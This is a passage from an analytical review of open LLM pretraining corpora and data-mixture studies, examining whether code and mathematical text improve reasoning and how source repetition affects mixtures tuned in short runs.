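The second version of RedPajama is less useful for such experiments because it contains only web pages. Together AI's *RedPajama-Data-v2* (2023) has over 100 trillion raw tokens in five languages from 84 Common Crawl snapshots, with about 30 trillion left after filtering and deduplication. Each page in the filtered part has more than 40 quality measurements, so developers can apply their own filters. Together AI advises them to add other datasets for code and scientific articles.

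Some of these measurements show why web corpora tend to contain little technical text. One, from the rules used to make C4, is the proportion of curly brackets on a page, and another is the proportion of words that contain no letters. Both help to find menus and stray scripts, but programs and LaTeX formulas are also full of brackets and symbols, so a strict filter probably removes many useful pages about programming and mathematics. Developers who want this material have to collect it separately, as Google did for Minerva.

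*OpenWebMath* (2023) describes an open dataset of mathematical web pages, similar to the one Google used to train Minerva but with 14.7 billion tokens instead of 17.5 billion. Its developers extracted LaTeX formulas from web pages, removed menus and other boilerplate, and filtered the rest for quality. The dataset includes forum questions with answers, teaching material and blogs on mathematics, physics and computer science. The developers report that models trained on it did better at mathematics than models trained on 20 times as many general tokens.

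Proof-Pile-2, also from 2023, combines OpenWebMath with research papers and mathematical code. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trace its arXiv papers to RedPajama. The code is the Algebraic Stack, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as mathematical proofs and code. RedPajama has 28 billion tokens of arXiv text, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives 12.2 billion for OpenWebMath and 11.8 billion for the Algebraic Stack. By these figures, papers make up about half of Proof-Pile-2 and the other two parts about a quarter each.

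A gain from training on all of Proof-Pile-2 therefore cannot show which view is right, because the corpus contains research papers, worked answers from web forums and code. Llemma, the mathematical model in the box-tracking experiment, was trained on all three. But the three parts are separate files, so researchers can also train on just one.

### The mixtures of recent open models

By 2025, several developers were publishing complete training mixtures for large models. The table compares RedPajama with the first and longest pretraining stage of three of these models. The figures for SmolLM3 (from Hugging Face) and Marin (an open project at Stanford) come from *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026). For RedPajama and Olmo 3, "Mathematics" includes arXiv papers in LaTeX.

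| Corpus or model | Web text | Code | Mathematics | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-V1 | 87.0% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 5.8% |
| Olmo 3 | 76.1% | 6.9% | 3.4% | 13.6% (academic PDFs) |
| SmolLM3 | 79.8% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| Marin | 92.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% | none |

Yamaguchi and colleagues list Olmo 3 with 7.1% code and 12.6% academic PDFs. Those shares come from a smaller mixture of about 150 billion tokens that Ettinger and colleagues released for experiments, while this report's table uses the 5.9 trillion tokens used to train the actual models.

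All three models were trained on code and mathematics, so none of them can show what a model trained without either would do. Developers use different proportions, and the Allen Institute for AI has changed its own more than once. *Dolma* (2024) describes the three-trillion-token corpus for the institute's first OLMo model, which includes 342 billion tokens of GitHub code, or about 11%. Code fell to about 2% in OLMo 2 and rose to 6.9% in Olmo 3. Academic papers rose from about 1.5% in OLMo 2 to 13.6% in Olmo 3 because of a new collection of scanned and digital PDFs.

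To choose the share of each source in Olmo 3's training data, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures. Each model had 30 million parameters and was trained on 3 billion tokens. For each test in a set of simple benchmarks, they fitted a formula that predicts the score from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the highest predicted average score. They limited repetition of any source to roughly four to seven passes.

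The search greatly increased the amount of code and mathematics. Code made up 1.5% of the available text and 6.9% of the final mixture, so the models trained on it about three times. Mathematical web pages went from 34 billion tokens to 152 billion, so the models trained on them about four and a half times. The models trained on only a little over half of the available web text.

This is some evidence for the efficiency claim, because a developer with trillions of tokens of web text still preferred to repeat code and mathematics. But the benchmarks included programming and mathematics, so the search may have favoured code and mathematical pages because each improves performance in its own subject. The result does not show that code made the models better at reasoning in other subjects. Models with 30 million parameters are also far too small to solve most problems that take several steps,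 so the researchers measured how well the models predicted the text of the answers.

Experiments on open data are more relevant than they were in 2022 because a model trained on such data can now score about as high on MATH as models trained on unreleased data. The largest Olmo 3 reasoning model, whose training data is public for every stage, scored 96.2% after post-training. Two Qwen 3 models of the same size, released without their training data, scored 95.4% and 96.7%. Olmo 3's score cannot be attributed to its initial pretraining mixture alone, because its developers added a midtraining phase of 100 billion tokens with more code, more mathematics and worked reasoning.

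Yamaguchi and colleagues briefly trained models on artificial sequences of interlocking brackets, then pretrained each model on one of these open mixtures. They used four mixtures, including C4 without any code. The brackets contain no facts or natural language, so any benefit must come from their structure. If code and mathematics teach a model the same thing, the brackets should help less when the mixture contains more code and mathematics. In 9 of 12 combinations of mixture and model size, the brackets improved average scores by at least 0.6 points, and the benefit did not depend on the proportion of code and mathematics.

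Artificial sequences helped only when they improved a model's ability to retrieve words from far back in a text. This fits the idea that code trains models on long-range dependencies, but it also suggests that ordinary amounts of code do not provide the full benefit. The tests covered reading, science questions, common sense and predicting a missing last word, so it is still unknown whether the brackets would help with a derivation.

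Recent models still use RedPajama data. *ZGCM-1* (2026), from the Zhongguancun Academy, presents a fully open model with 7 billion parameters that scores 97.1% on a 500-problem version of MATH after post-training. Its developers took code from repositories and code-rich web pages, and combined RedPajama's arXiv papers in LaTeX with a filtered set of newer ones. Olmo 3 also uses RedPajama's arXiv papers, which end in April 2023, because LaTeX preserves the formulas.

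Meta adopted Minerva's rules for processing arXiv papers for LLaMA, and Weber and colleagues then imitated them for RedPajama. Proof-Pile-2, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and ZGCM-1 all used RedPajama's copy of the papers. Results from different teams on the value of arXiv text are therefore less independent than they look. If the processing lost something useful, such as the references that link one result to another, it is missing from the training data of all these models.

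## What happens when code replaces ordinary text

Two teams have used open corpora to replace ordinary text with code and retrain models. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 64 models for *To Code, or Not to Code?*, taking their ordinary text from SlimPajama. Petty and colleagues mixed web pages and code in many proportions and trained five models on each mixture. Both teams controlled the total amount of training, which Ma and colleagues had not done when they reported that code improves reasoning.

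### A text-only baseline that includes research papers

Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere removed GitHub and StackExchange from SlimPajama and used the remaining 503 billion tokens as their ordinary text. They kept the arXiv papers. Papers make up 4.6% of SlimPajama and the two removed sources 8.5%, so papers are about 5% of the rest, or some 20 billion tokens in a run of 400 billion. Google collected about as many tokens of papers for Minerva. The "text-only" model was therefore trained on very little code but a fair amount of scientific text. Comparing it with models trained on more code can test whether code helps, but cannot show how a model would reason with neither code nor scientific text.

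The code came from The Stack, an open collection of GitHub files under permissive licences. Aryabumi and colleagues kept the 25 most common programming languages, 139 billion tokens in all, and put Markdown, HTML and similar markup files in a separate set. They trained most of their models at 470 million parameters and only a few at 2.8 billion, because a run of 200 billion tokens took 4,736 chip-hours at the smaller size and 13,824 at the larger.

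They sorted their tests into three groups. The "natural language reasoning" group has eleven tests. Five involve answering questions, two involve judging what follows from a statement or which cause is more plausible, and two involve choosing the most sensible continuation of a story or description. One involves identifying the noun a pronoun refers to, and one consists of easy school science questions. The models answered without sample questions and without writing any steps. These tests require common sense, vocabulary and some knowledge, but hardly any of their questions involve a chain of results like the one in the cookie problem from GSM8K. The "world knowledge" group has two tests of factual recall, and the coding group has two tests of writing short Python functions.

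### Six shares of code

The most direct test with a fixed amount of training data used six models with 470 million parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens. Code made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the tokens. The model with 25% code had the best reasoning score, a relative 3.4% above the model with none. Scores held up until code reached 75% and then fell quickly. The model trained only on code scored 18.3% below the model with none.

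World knowledge was already 3.4% lower with 25% code, and it was 31% lower with 75% and 86% lower with only code. This is unsurprising because code contains few facts about the world. Scores on the coding tests rose steadily with the share of code, from zero for the model with none.

These are all relative changes. A text-only model trained for 400 billion tokens scored 49.0% on the reasoning tests. If the baseline in this experiment scored about the same, the gain of 3.4% is less than two percentage points, and the loss of 18.3% is about nine points, which would leave a score of roughly 40%. Guessing gets between 25% and 50% on nearly all of these tests, so the model trained only on code probably did little better than guessing.

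The gain at 25% only weakly supports the efficiency claim. Fifty billion tokens of code helped slightly more than the fifty billion tokens of text they replaced. Shen and colleagues ran a similar test, also with SlimPajama, and found no difference on mostly similar benchmarks when code replaced 24% of the web text. Scores stayed flat between 25% and 75% code, which is perhaps more interesting. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of text and 150 billion of code did about as well on tests of everyday English as models trained on far more text, so at this size a model seems to need surprisingly little prose to reach its limit on those tests.

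### Code first and text afterwards

Aryabumi and colleagues found larger gains when they changed the order of the training data. They trained one model on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion of ordinary text. Another model started on equal parts of code and text before moving to text. In both cases they kept 10% code in the second half to make the change less abrupt. The table shows scores for the 470-million-parameter models, with token counts in billions. The last column gives the reasoning score after a further 40 billion tokens of selected data.

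| Training | Text | Code | Reasoning | World knowledge | Coding | Reasoning after the final phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 400 | 0 | 49.0 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 54.1 |
| Half code throughout | 200 | 200 | 51.8 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 53.2 |
| Half code, then text | 280 | 120 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 4.8 | 54.9 |
| Code, then text | 180 | 220 | 53.3 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 52.1 |

Before the final phase, the model that started on code had the best reasoning score, beating the text-only model by 4.3 points, a relative gain of 8.8%. The model that started on half code beat the text-only model by 4.0 points, or 8.2%. The researchers report a 3.2% gain for the model trained on half code throughout, but the scores in their table work out to 5.7%.

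These are respectable gains for a fixed amount of training. The model that started on code saw fewer than half as many tokens of text as the text-only model, yet it scored higher on tests written in English and matched it on world knowledge. The order clearly mattered too, because this model beat the one trained on half code throughout by 1.5 points, even though it saw slightly more code overall. One likely reason is that it spent the second half of its training on the kind of text that the tests use.

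However, the text-only model trained in one continuous run, while the two best models trained in two stages. The researchers don't report a model that trained on text in two stages, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the change of stage itself, for example through a different learning rate.

The models with code followed the same pattern at 2.8 billion parameters. Reasoning scores improved by only 5% to 9% over the smaller models, while world knowledge and coding scores nearly tripled. At this size, Aryabumi and colleagues spell out comparisons only between models that all had code, so the results show that the order still mattered but not how much code helped.

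The team also compared open-ended answers to 200 prompts unrelated to programming, with another Cohere model as the judge. The models trained with code won more often than the text-only model by 6.6 points, or about 13 prompts, which could easily be luck.

### The final phase

Aryabumi and colleagues then gave these models a midtraining phase they call "cooldown", with 40 billion tokens, 20% of them code and the rest high-quality text, mathematics, and instructions with answers. The text-only model gained 5.1 points, more than any model had gained from early code, and overtook both the model that started on code and the model with half code throughout. It ended 0.8 points behind the best model, so the relative advantage from early code fell from 8.2% to 1.5%.

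This result weakens the case for a lot of early code more than the case for code in general, because the text-only model received 8 billion tokens of code in the final phase. Aryabumi and colleagues also took the model trained first on half code and then on text, and ran its final phase once with code and once without. The reasoning score rose by 1.9 points (a relative 3.6%) with code and did not improve without it. A small amount of code late in training may therefore raise scores on these tests as much as a large amount early on.

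But the same final phase took 1.2 points off the score of the model that had started on code, and there is no obvious reason why more good data should do that. The researchers don't report repeating any run with a different random starting point, so differences of a point or two between these models may be noise.

### Better code and other kinds of code

In another set of experiments, the researchers trained each model on 200 billion tokens of code alone and varied the kind of code. The table gives relative changes from a model trained on ordinary GitHub code.

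| Part of the code replaced | Reasoning | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| 20% with markup such as Markdown and HTML | +2.8% | −15.7% |
| 15% with GitHub issues, StackExchange and Jupyter notebooks | +6.3% | −9.4% |
| 10% with generated, formally verified Python problems | +9.0% | +44.9% |

The first two replacements contain much more English than program files do. A model that has read almost nothing but code will probably improve on English tests when it gets any English, so these gains do not show that notebooks or forum answers teach reasoning. The verified Python problems are better evidence for code, but the researchers did not publish the dataset, and the problems may also include descriptions in words. When the team used the same problems in a model that later trained on text, the gain in reasoning shrank to 2%, about one point.

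### The one test with several steps

In an appendix, Aryabumi and colleagues report that code at any stage improved the GSM8K scores of their 470-million-parameter models, tested after the final phase. The best model had seen code at every stage, and they give the improvement as 2.9% to 4.12%, a relative gain of 42%. That is 12 to 16 more problems on a test set of somewhat over a thousand, a difference that chance alone could produce, and the model still failed on 24 of every 25 problems.

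This is the only result in the study that bears directly on multi-step reasoning. It is in the direction the code hypothesis predicts but is too small to confirm the hypothesis, and *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* provides evidence against it. The main findings, on the eleven "reasoning" tests, show that a moderate share of code does not harm a small model's general language ability and may improve it a little.

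### What code did to 374-million-parameter models

Petty and colleagues chose their tests based on a more specific idea. Programs combine a limited set of parts, such as variables and functions, in many ways, so training on code might help a model understand familiar words in combinations it has never seen. Linguists call this ability compositional generalisation.

They measured it by training each pretrained model on a task and then testing it on new combinations. In one task, the model turns an English sentence into a logical form. For "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed", a simplified version of the answer is `eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on = *bed))`. In some test sentences, a known word plays a new role. For example, "hedgehog" may appear in training only as the thing eaten and in the test as the eater. Other test sentences have a new structure, such as a phrase like "on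 the bed" describing the subject when such phrases described only objects in training. Another task asks the model to turn active sentences into passive ones, so both the question and the answer are in English.

For each task, the researchers fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share of code. The table gives the accuracies these lines predict for the additive model, trained on 132 billion tokens of text and 132 billion of code, and for its text-only control, trained on 264 billion tokens.

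| Task | Half code | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified logical form, new structure | 24% | 15% |
| Simplified logical form, known word in a new role | 98% | 98% |
| Full logical form, new structure | 1% | 1% |
| Full logical form, known word in a new role | 95% | 95% |
| Active to passive sentences | 64% | 82% |

Code made a clear difference on one of the four logical-form tests, the simplified form with new structures. On the others, the models were already almost perfect or could hardly do the task. Replacing half of the tokens with code raised accuracy on the simplified form by nearly ten points, and extra training cannot explain the gain because the total number of tokens was the same. In the fixed-budget runs, accuracy similarly rose by about 1.5 points for every additional 10% of code.

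The improvement on logical forms came from assigning the right noun to the right role. Logical forms look like code, so Petty and colleagues checked whether the models had only learned to close their brackets, but code made almost no difference to how many answers had balanced parentheses. This careful experiment gives some support to the idea that programs teach a model how parts fit together. But the ability seems not to carry over to answers in ordinary English, since code lowered accuracy on the passive sentences by 18 points.

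The passive-sentence scores also show a weakness in the method. The line for the code models starts at 78% and the line for the text-only models at 91%, although both should start from the same model, the one without code. Accuracy probably dropped sharply with the first addition of code, which a straight line cannot describe.

### Arithmetic and elimination

The researchers then tested the models on BIG-bench, leaving out the tasks that involve programming. Arithmetic improved most. With a fixed budget, accuracy on multiple-choice calculations rose until code made up 40% to 50% of the tokens and then tended to fall. In the additive setting, accuracy kept rising up to 50% code, the largest share tested. The fitted lines rise from 17% to 34% accuracy on three-digit problems and from 19% to 39% on five-digit problems.

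The multiplication scores suggest that the models were not calculating. At 50% code, the fitted score is 30% for two-digit numbers and 39% for five-digit numbers, but it should fall as the numbers get longer, because multiplying them gets harder. The models also had to pick an answer without writing anything down. These problems weaken what otherwise looks like the best evidence in either study that code helps a model to work through several steps, since multiplying two five-digit numbers takes many.

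A sample question suggests how a model could score well without calculating. It asks for 68824 times 42716 and offers seven answers, two of which are the words "banana" and "house". A model that rules out the words and guesses among the five numbers will be right 20% of the time, which is about what the models without code achieved. Rounding the factors to 70,000 and 40,000 gives a product of about 2.8 billion, which rules out the answers with eight and twelve digits. Guessing among the remaining three gives 33%. If the other questions are similar, most of the gain may come from better estimates of how many digits a product should have. Code contains many numbers, so a model could well learn this from it, but estimating length is very different from working through a series of steps that depend on earlier results.

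Other tasks got worse. With a fixed budget, fitted scores fell between no code and all code by 8 points on general knowledge and 9 on a task about shared parts of words. In the additive setting, the models kept all 132 billion tokens of text, but general knowledge fell at about the same rate, so lost text cannot be the whole explanation. Petty and colleagues suspect that a smaller proportion of natural language weakens the tendencies that help a model with linguistic tasks. Learning code may also leave less room for facts in a model with only 374 million parameters.

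One of the tasks where performance fell tests verbal reasoning with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the devil has any power over someone whose soul was lost in the post. The models trained without code answered about 55% of these questions correctly, which is close to guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

### Does code help on average?

Across dozens of tasks, any change to the training data will raise some scores and lower others, so Petty and colleagues tested whether their results differed from chance. For every BIG-bench task, they calculated the slope of the line relating the score to the share of code. They then shuffled the code shares within each task to remove any real connection and recalculated the slopes. If code did nothing, the real and shuffled slopes would have about the same distribution. To see how large a difference chance could produce, they pooled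 the two sets of slopes and split them at random 10,000 times.

For multiple-choice tasks with a fixed budget, the real slopes were significantly more spread out than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002), and their upper quartile, the value that only the best quarter of tasks exceed, was significantly higher (p = 0.006). The average slope and the lower quartile did not differ significantly. So code made models better at some tasks and changed their abilities in both directions, but there was no significant improvement on average.

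In their discussion, the researchers write that code tends to improve performance in aggregate, and they recommend more code for chatbots than the Pile or Dolma contains. Their test supports a narrower conclusion, that code helps on the tasks it suits. The recommendation is reasonable for a developer who values those tasks, but one who cares mainly about facts and language could conclude the opposite.

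### From small models to large ones

Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards and could barely reason in several steps, so there was little multi-step reasoning to observe. Their results are useful for larger models only if a mixture's effect stays roughly the same as models and training runs grow. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) calls this assumption rank invariance, meaning that a mixture that beats another in a small model will also beat it in a large one.

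There is decent evidence that mixtures that work well for small models also work well for larger ones. For *Olmix*, the method behind Olmo 3's mixture, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models, one very small and one with a billion parameters, on the same mixtures. The correlation between the two models' rankings of the mixtures was about 0.9 when the small model had at least 15 million parameters, but 0.73 when it had one million. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) reports that experiments below a billion parameters can predict the best mixture for an 8-billion-parameter model. In *MergeMix* (2026), a midtraining mixture tuned on an 8-billion-parameter model also worked at 16 billion and beat a hand-tuned mixture.

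Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) report a less reassuring result in *The Magic Correlations*. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine data mixtures. When they replaced lightly filtered web text with text selected for its educational value, accuracy on tests of logical inference between sentences rose by 5.0 points in the smaller model but fell by 4.4 points in the larger one. The same change improved accuracy on science questions at both sizes. The reversal came from changing the web text, so it is not direct evidence about code. The mixtures also contained 25%, 35% or 45% code, but the shares of Wikipedia, papers, forum answers and books rose along with it, so the effect of code alone cannot be isolated.

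Fan and colleagues also found that mixtures that made models better at one common-sense test often made them worse at another. An average over eleven tests, like the one Aryabumi and colleagues report, can hide such changes. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) cites a further difficulty, that the choice of mixture may be sensitive to small changes in the training settings.

### Repetition in longer runs

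Model size is only one of the things that change between an experiment and a full training run. The full run is also much longer, and a limited source has to repeat more often to keep the same share of it. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, argue that this is a main reason why mixtures tuned in short runs fail in long ones. The number of passes over a source is:

passes = *T* × *h* / *n*

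A training run of *T* tokens makes *hT/n* passes over a source, where *h* is the source's share of the run and *n* is its size in tokens. If *h* and *n* stay the same, the number of passes grows with *T*. According to earlier research that Zhou and colleagues cite, about four passes over a dataset are nearly as good as new data, and further passes help less and less.

They combined WikiText, a 117-million-token collection of good Wikipedia articles, with a web crawl so large that it never repeated. For each run length, they searched for the share of WikiText that gave the lowest prediction error on unseen WikiText articles. The table shows the results for a model with 1.17 billion parameters. The last column applies the formula above.

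| Tokens in the run | Best share of WikiText | Passes over WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 2.0 |
| 468 million | 70% | 2.8 |
| 935 million | 30% | 2.4 |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 4.8 |
| 3.74 billion | 15% | 4.8 |

The best share of WikiText fell from 100% to 15% as the run became 16 times longer, while the best number of passes changed much less. A developer who applied the first row's 100% share to the longest run would repeat WikiText 32 times.

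As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose shrinking the sources along with the run. For a test with a sixteenth of the tokens, they kept a sixteenth of each source, so *T* and *n* shrank together and the number of passes stayed the same. With this correction, the shortest test of the 1.17-billion-parameter model gave a best share of 5%, which is 10 points from the true optimum. Without it, the error was 85 points. Ordinary extrapolation matched this accuracy when the researchers used several runs of increasing length, but together those runs used up to 94% as many tokens as the full one. The remedy failed for their smallest model, with 30 million parameters. The best mixture for that model repeated WikiText about 24 times, and a sixteenth of the articles was too little text to learn from.

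### How much code fits into a long run

The same arithmetic applies to the finding that 25% code is best. Aryabumi and colleagues had 139 billion tokens of code, and 25% of a 200-billion-token run is 50 billion, so no file needed to appear twice. The longest pretraining stage of Olmo 3 used 5.9 trillion tokens. A quarter of that is about 1.5 trillion, more than ten times the code that Aryabumi and colleagues had.

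| Run | Code at 25% | Size of the code source | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, 200 billion tokens | 50 billion | 139 billion | 0.4 |
| Ten times longer, 2 trillion tokens | 500 billion | 139 billion | 3.6 |
| As long as Olmo 3, 5.9 trillion tokens | 1,475 billion | 139 billion | 10.6 |
| Short test that imitates the long run, 200 billion tokens | 50 billion | 4.7 billion | 10.6 |

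To learn how 25% code would work in a longer training run, a researcher would have to repeat the short experiment with only 4.7 billion tokens of code, read more than ten times. Neither Aryabumi and colleagues nor Petty and colleagues did this, because they were not trying to choose a mixture for a longer run. The 25% figure therefore comes from tests on fresh code. A developer could also collect more code instead of repeating it, but the extra code might be of lower quality.

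Chen and colleagues give an example of the same problem. If only 5% of the available data is code, a mixture with 40% code would repeat the code eight times. They limit repetition when searching for the best mixture. When they allowed more repetition, the search increased the share of web pages about software development and reduced the share about literature. The software pages were evidently more useful for the tests, which included programming and mathematics, and scarcity had kept their share down.

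Four passes over 139 billion tokens of code would supply at most 556 billion tokens, or 9.4% of a training run as long as Olmo 3's. Seven passes would supply 16.5%. Olmo 3 used 6.9% code. A large model can therefore have well below 25% code even if its developers found code as useful as the small experiments suggest.

Repetition matters even more for small, high-quality sources. The verified Python problems that gave Aryabumi and colleagues their largest gain, 9%, totaled 3.2 billion tokens. Making them 10% of a 200-billion-token run meant repeating them about six times. Making them 10% of a 5.9-trillion-token run would mean repeating them 184 times, and the gain is unlikely to hold at that level of repetition.

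Zhou and colleagues measured only prediction error on Wikipedia articles and biomedical abstracts, in models with up to 1.17 billion parameters. They did not test code or reasoning. Repeating code may work better or worse than repeating encyclopedia articles, and a model that learns a method from code might need fewer passes than one that memorises facts. Their formula holds for any source, but finding the best number of passes over code would take a separate experiment.

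## Programs alone or programs with explanations

Most experiments on code have counted any program file from GitHub as code, along with its comments and documentation. They therefore don't separate programs from explanations. The difference matters if models learn to reason from worked steps, because a program alone leaves out its intermediate results. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, which a Chinese team presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, is the largest attempt to test pure code separately.

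### Seven domains and three mixtures

The team collected about 10 trillion tokens and sorted them into seven domains: web text, pure code, code mixed with prose, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. Pure code came mainly from GitHub. The team excluded explanations from this domain and kept only files that were more than 60% code after comments and boilerplate were removed. The mixed domain contained notebooks, question-and-answer pages, Markdown documents and fragments of web-page markup. The mathematics domain combined arXiv papers, educational sites and problems the team generated.

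The researchers then trained models from scratch on three mixtures, one with every domain, one without pure code, and one without mathematics. When they removed a domain, they enlarged all the others in proportion to keep the total constant. The mixed domain stayed in all three.

The main models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. The paper doesn't report how many tokens each run used, but it lists 24,000 training steps with a batch of 2,048, which presumably means 49 million passages of text. At a typical length of 4,096 tokens, that would be about 200 billion tokens, or 2% of the corpus.

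### Pure code and mathematics scores

The model trained with pure code was much better at programming, as expected, but worse at most mathematics. The changes below are relative to the model trained without pure code.

| Test | Change when the mixture includes pure code |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.4% |
| CMath (Chinese school mathematics) | −3% |
| MathBench | −10.23% |
| CollegeMath | −12.48% |
| MATH | −22.64% |
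| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | −47.16% |
| Minerva-Math | −71.53% |
| Average for mathematics | −14.38% |

The paper gives no formula for these percentages, but they must be relative changes. On Minerva-Math, the team's smaller models score between 7% and 18% with all the data, so a loss of 71.53 percentage points is impossible. The average of −14.38% is also ambiguous. The seven changes in the table average −23.8%, so the paper's figure must either include the three other tests in the mathematics group or describe the change in the group's average score. The appendix says only that a group's score is the plain average of its tests.

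The appendix gives scores for four smaller models. Two are ordinary models with 1 and 5 billion parameters, and two are mixtures of experts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on a 500-problem version of MATH.

| Model | GSM8K, all data | GSM8K, no pure code | GSM8K, no mathematics | MATH, all data | MATH, no pure code | MATH, no mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
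| 1 billion parameters | 27.0 | 29.6 | 11.0 | 22.8 | 25.6 | 3.0 |
| 5 billion parameters | 64.6 | 63.1 | 44.3 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 11.6 |
| 16 experts | 46.4 | 49.7 | 22.3 | 24.0 | 27.0 | 8.8 |
| 32 experts | 54.6 | 56.5 | 25.3 | 26.4 | 33.6 | 7.0 |

All four models did better on MATH without pure code, by 2.8 to 7.4 points. With 500 problems, a three-point gap in any one model could be chance, but four gaps in the same direction probably are not. On GSM8K the differences are small, and one of them favours pure code. Neither result supports the idea that standalone programs teach a model to solve word problems.

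The larger losses are less certain. The Minerva-Math scores fit a test of 272 questions, the size of the undergraduate set Google used for Minerva. If that is the test size, the 32-expert model answered 27 correctly with pure code and 37 without it, while the 5-billion model answered 49 correctly with pure code and 39 without it. On OlympiadBench, all four smaller models did better with pure code, whereas the main result was a 47.16% loss. The researchers nevertheless describe the smaller models' results as consistent with their main findings.

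The appendix also contains at least one copying error. The two mixture-of-experts models have identical averages, to the second decimal, in four of the five test groups, although their individual scores differ. The mathematics averages are not duplicated, and they are 1.3 to 5.0 points lower with pure code in all four models.

### Harmful code or missing mathematics

When the training budget is fixed, adding code displaces other text, so a lower score may come from the code or from the loss of that text. When the team removed pure code, every other domain grew, including mathematics. If pure code made up 20% of the mixture and mathematics 10%, for example, removing the code would raise the share of mathematics to 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5%, so the model would train on a quarter more mathematics. The paper does not report the real shares, but it gives a usual range for code of 10% to 30% of a developer's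 corpus.

The appendix scores allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. For the 5-billion model, the normal amount of mathematics raised the MATH score by 26.4 points, from 11.6% to 38.0%. If the score kept rising at the same rate, a quarter more mathematics would add another 6.6 points. Removing pure code actually added 7.4. Across the four models, this calculation predicts an average gain of about five points, which matches the actual average. The estimate is generous, because returns usually diminish, and it depends on the assumed 20%. But it suggests that most of the loss on MATH could come from training on less mathematics, and the researchers write that code takes budget from mathematical data. A run that replaced pure code with web text alone, leaving the amount of mathematics unchanged, would have tested this.

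The reason hardly matters for the efficiency claim, because pure code improved mathematics less than an equal amount of the rest of the mixture did.

Mathematical text made a much larger difference. Without the mathematics domain, scores on GSM8K fell by more than half in three of the models, and scores on MATH fell by 63% to 87%. However, the 5-billion model solved 44.3% of GSM8K when trained without the arXiv papers, the educational sites and the generated problems. The remaining web pages and notebooks contain some mathematics, but this result fits poorly with the claim that models can't reason without a special supply of it.

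The team also reports trade-offs in programming. Including mathematics in the data raised the main model's score on CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, by 37.11%, and on the similar LiveCodeBench by 11.26%. It lowered the score by 17.30% on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict a short program's output or find an input that gives a certain output. These effects do not hold up well in the smaller models. On CodeForces, 8 of the 12 models scored 1.17%, which looks like the bottom of the scale, and the 5-billion model scored 5.85% without mathematics and 1.17% with it. On CruxEval, all four models did better when their data included mathematics.

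Pure code improved all four models' scores on CruxEval. The 5-billion model scored 35.9% with pure code and 28.1% without it, and the 32-expert model scored 24.8% with it and 10.6% without it. Working out what a program returns requires following variables through several changes, which is one of the skills that supporters of the code hypothesis expect programs to teach. Pure code improved that skill, but the improvement did not carry over to mathematics.

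### Why earlier studies found the opposite

Earlier studies by Ma and colleagues and by Aryabumi and colleagues reported that code helps reasoning. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* attributes its disagreement with them partly to different definitions of code. Aryabumi and colleagues counted Markdown, CSS and HTML files as code in some runs, and much of that material is ordinary web text in a structured layout. The newer corpus puts such files in its mixed domain, so the models with and without pure code were both trained on plenty of them.

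This explains only part of the difference, because the runs behind Aryabumi and colleagues' 25% result kept markup separate. It probably matters more that their program files still had comments and that their text-only model was trained on very little code of either kind. The newer "no pure code" model was trained on notebooks and programming forums throughout. At 5 billion parameters, it still solved 25% of HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, compared with 48.8% for the model trained with pure code. Some code may help a little while adding more bare programs does nothing, so both studies could be right.

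The tests differ too, since the newer paper found its large losses in mathematics, which the earlier study hardly tested. On everyday common sense, its main model lost 2.11% on PIQA and 2.39% on HellaSwag when it trained on pure code. (The paper calls these two tests "comprehensive reasoning", but neither requires a long chain of steps.)

The team compared only one share of pure code with none, so its experiments cannot show whether a smaller share would have reduced performance less. Fan and colleagues tested nine mixtures with different shares of code. In their model with 1 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag fell as the share of code rose (a correlation of −0.94), and PIQA showed a weaker decline (−0.77). Accuracy on three other tests, including one on social situations, tended to rise with the share of code, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.51. With only nine mixtures, correlations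 that weak could well be due to chance, and the shares of other sources also rose with the code. Fan and colleagues suggest that code contains few descriptions of the physical world, which would explain why accuracy falls most on tests about everyday objects and actions.

### The run that is missing

The 2026 paper concludes that code mixed with text explains the gains that others had credited to code. Its experiments do not test this directly, because the researchers never removed mixed code from the training data. A full test would need four models: one trained with both pure and mixed code, one with only pure code, one with only mixed code, and one with neither. The researchers trained only the first and third. Comparing these two shows that pure code adds little when a model also trains on mixed code, but it does not show how much the mixed code contributes.

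An earlier project comes closer to testing that. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MathCoder2*, collected 16.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, textbooks, generated text and programs that use mathematical software. They then had a Llama model go through these texts, pick out each substantial calculation and write a short program for it. For the problem about Beth's cookies, an entry might look like this:

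```
Conditions needed:
1. Beth bakes 4 batches.
2. Each batch has 2 dozen cookies.
Computation expression: 4 × 2 × 12
Computation result: 96
Python code snippet:
cookies = 4 * 2 * 12
print(cookies)
```

The entry includes, along with the code, the 96 and the meaning of the 4 and the 2. The researchers ran every snippet and kept only those whose output matched the stated result, which left 2.7 billion of 3.1 billion tokens.

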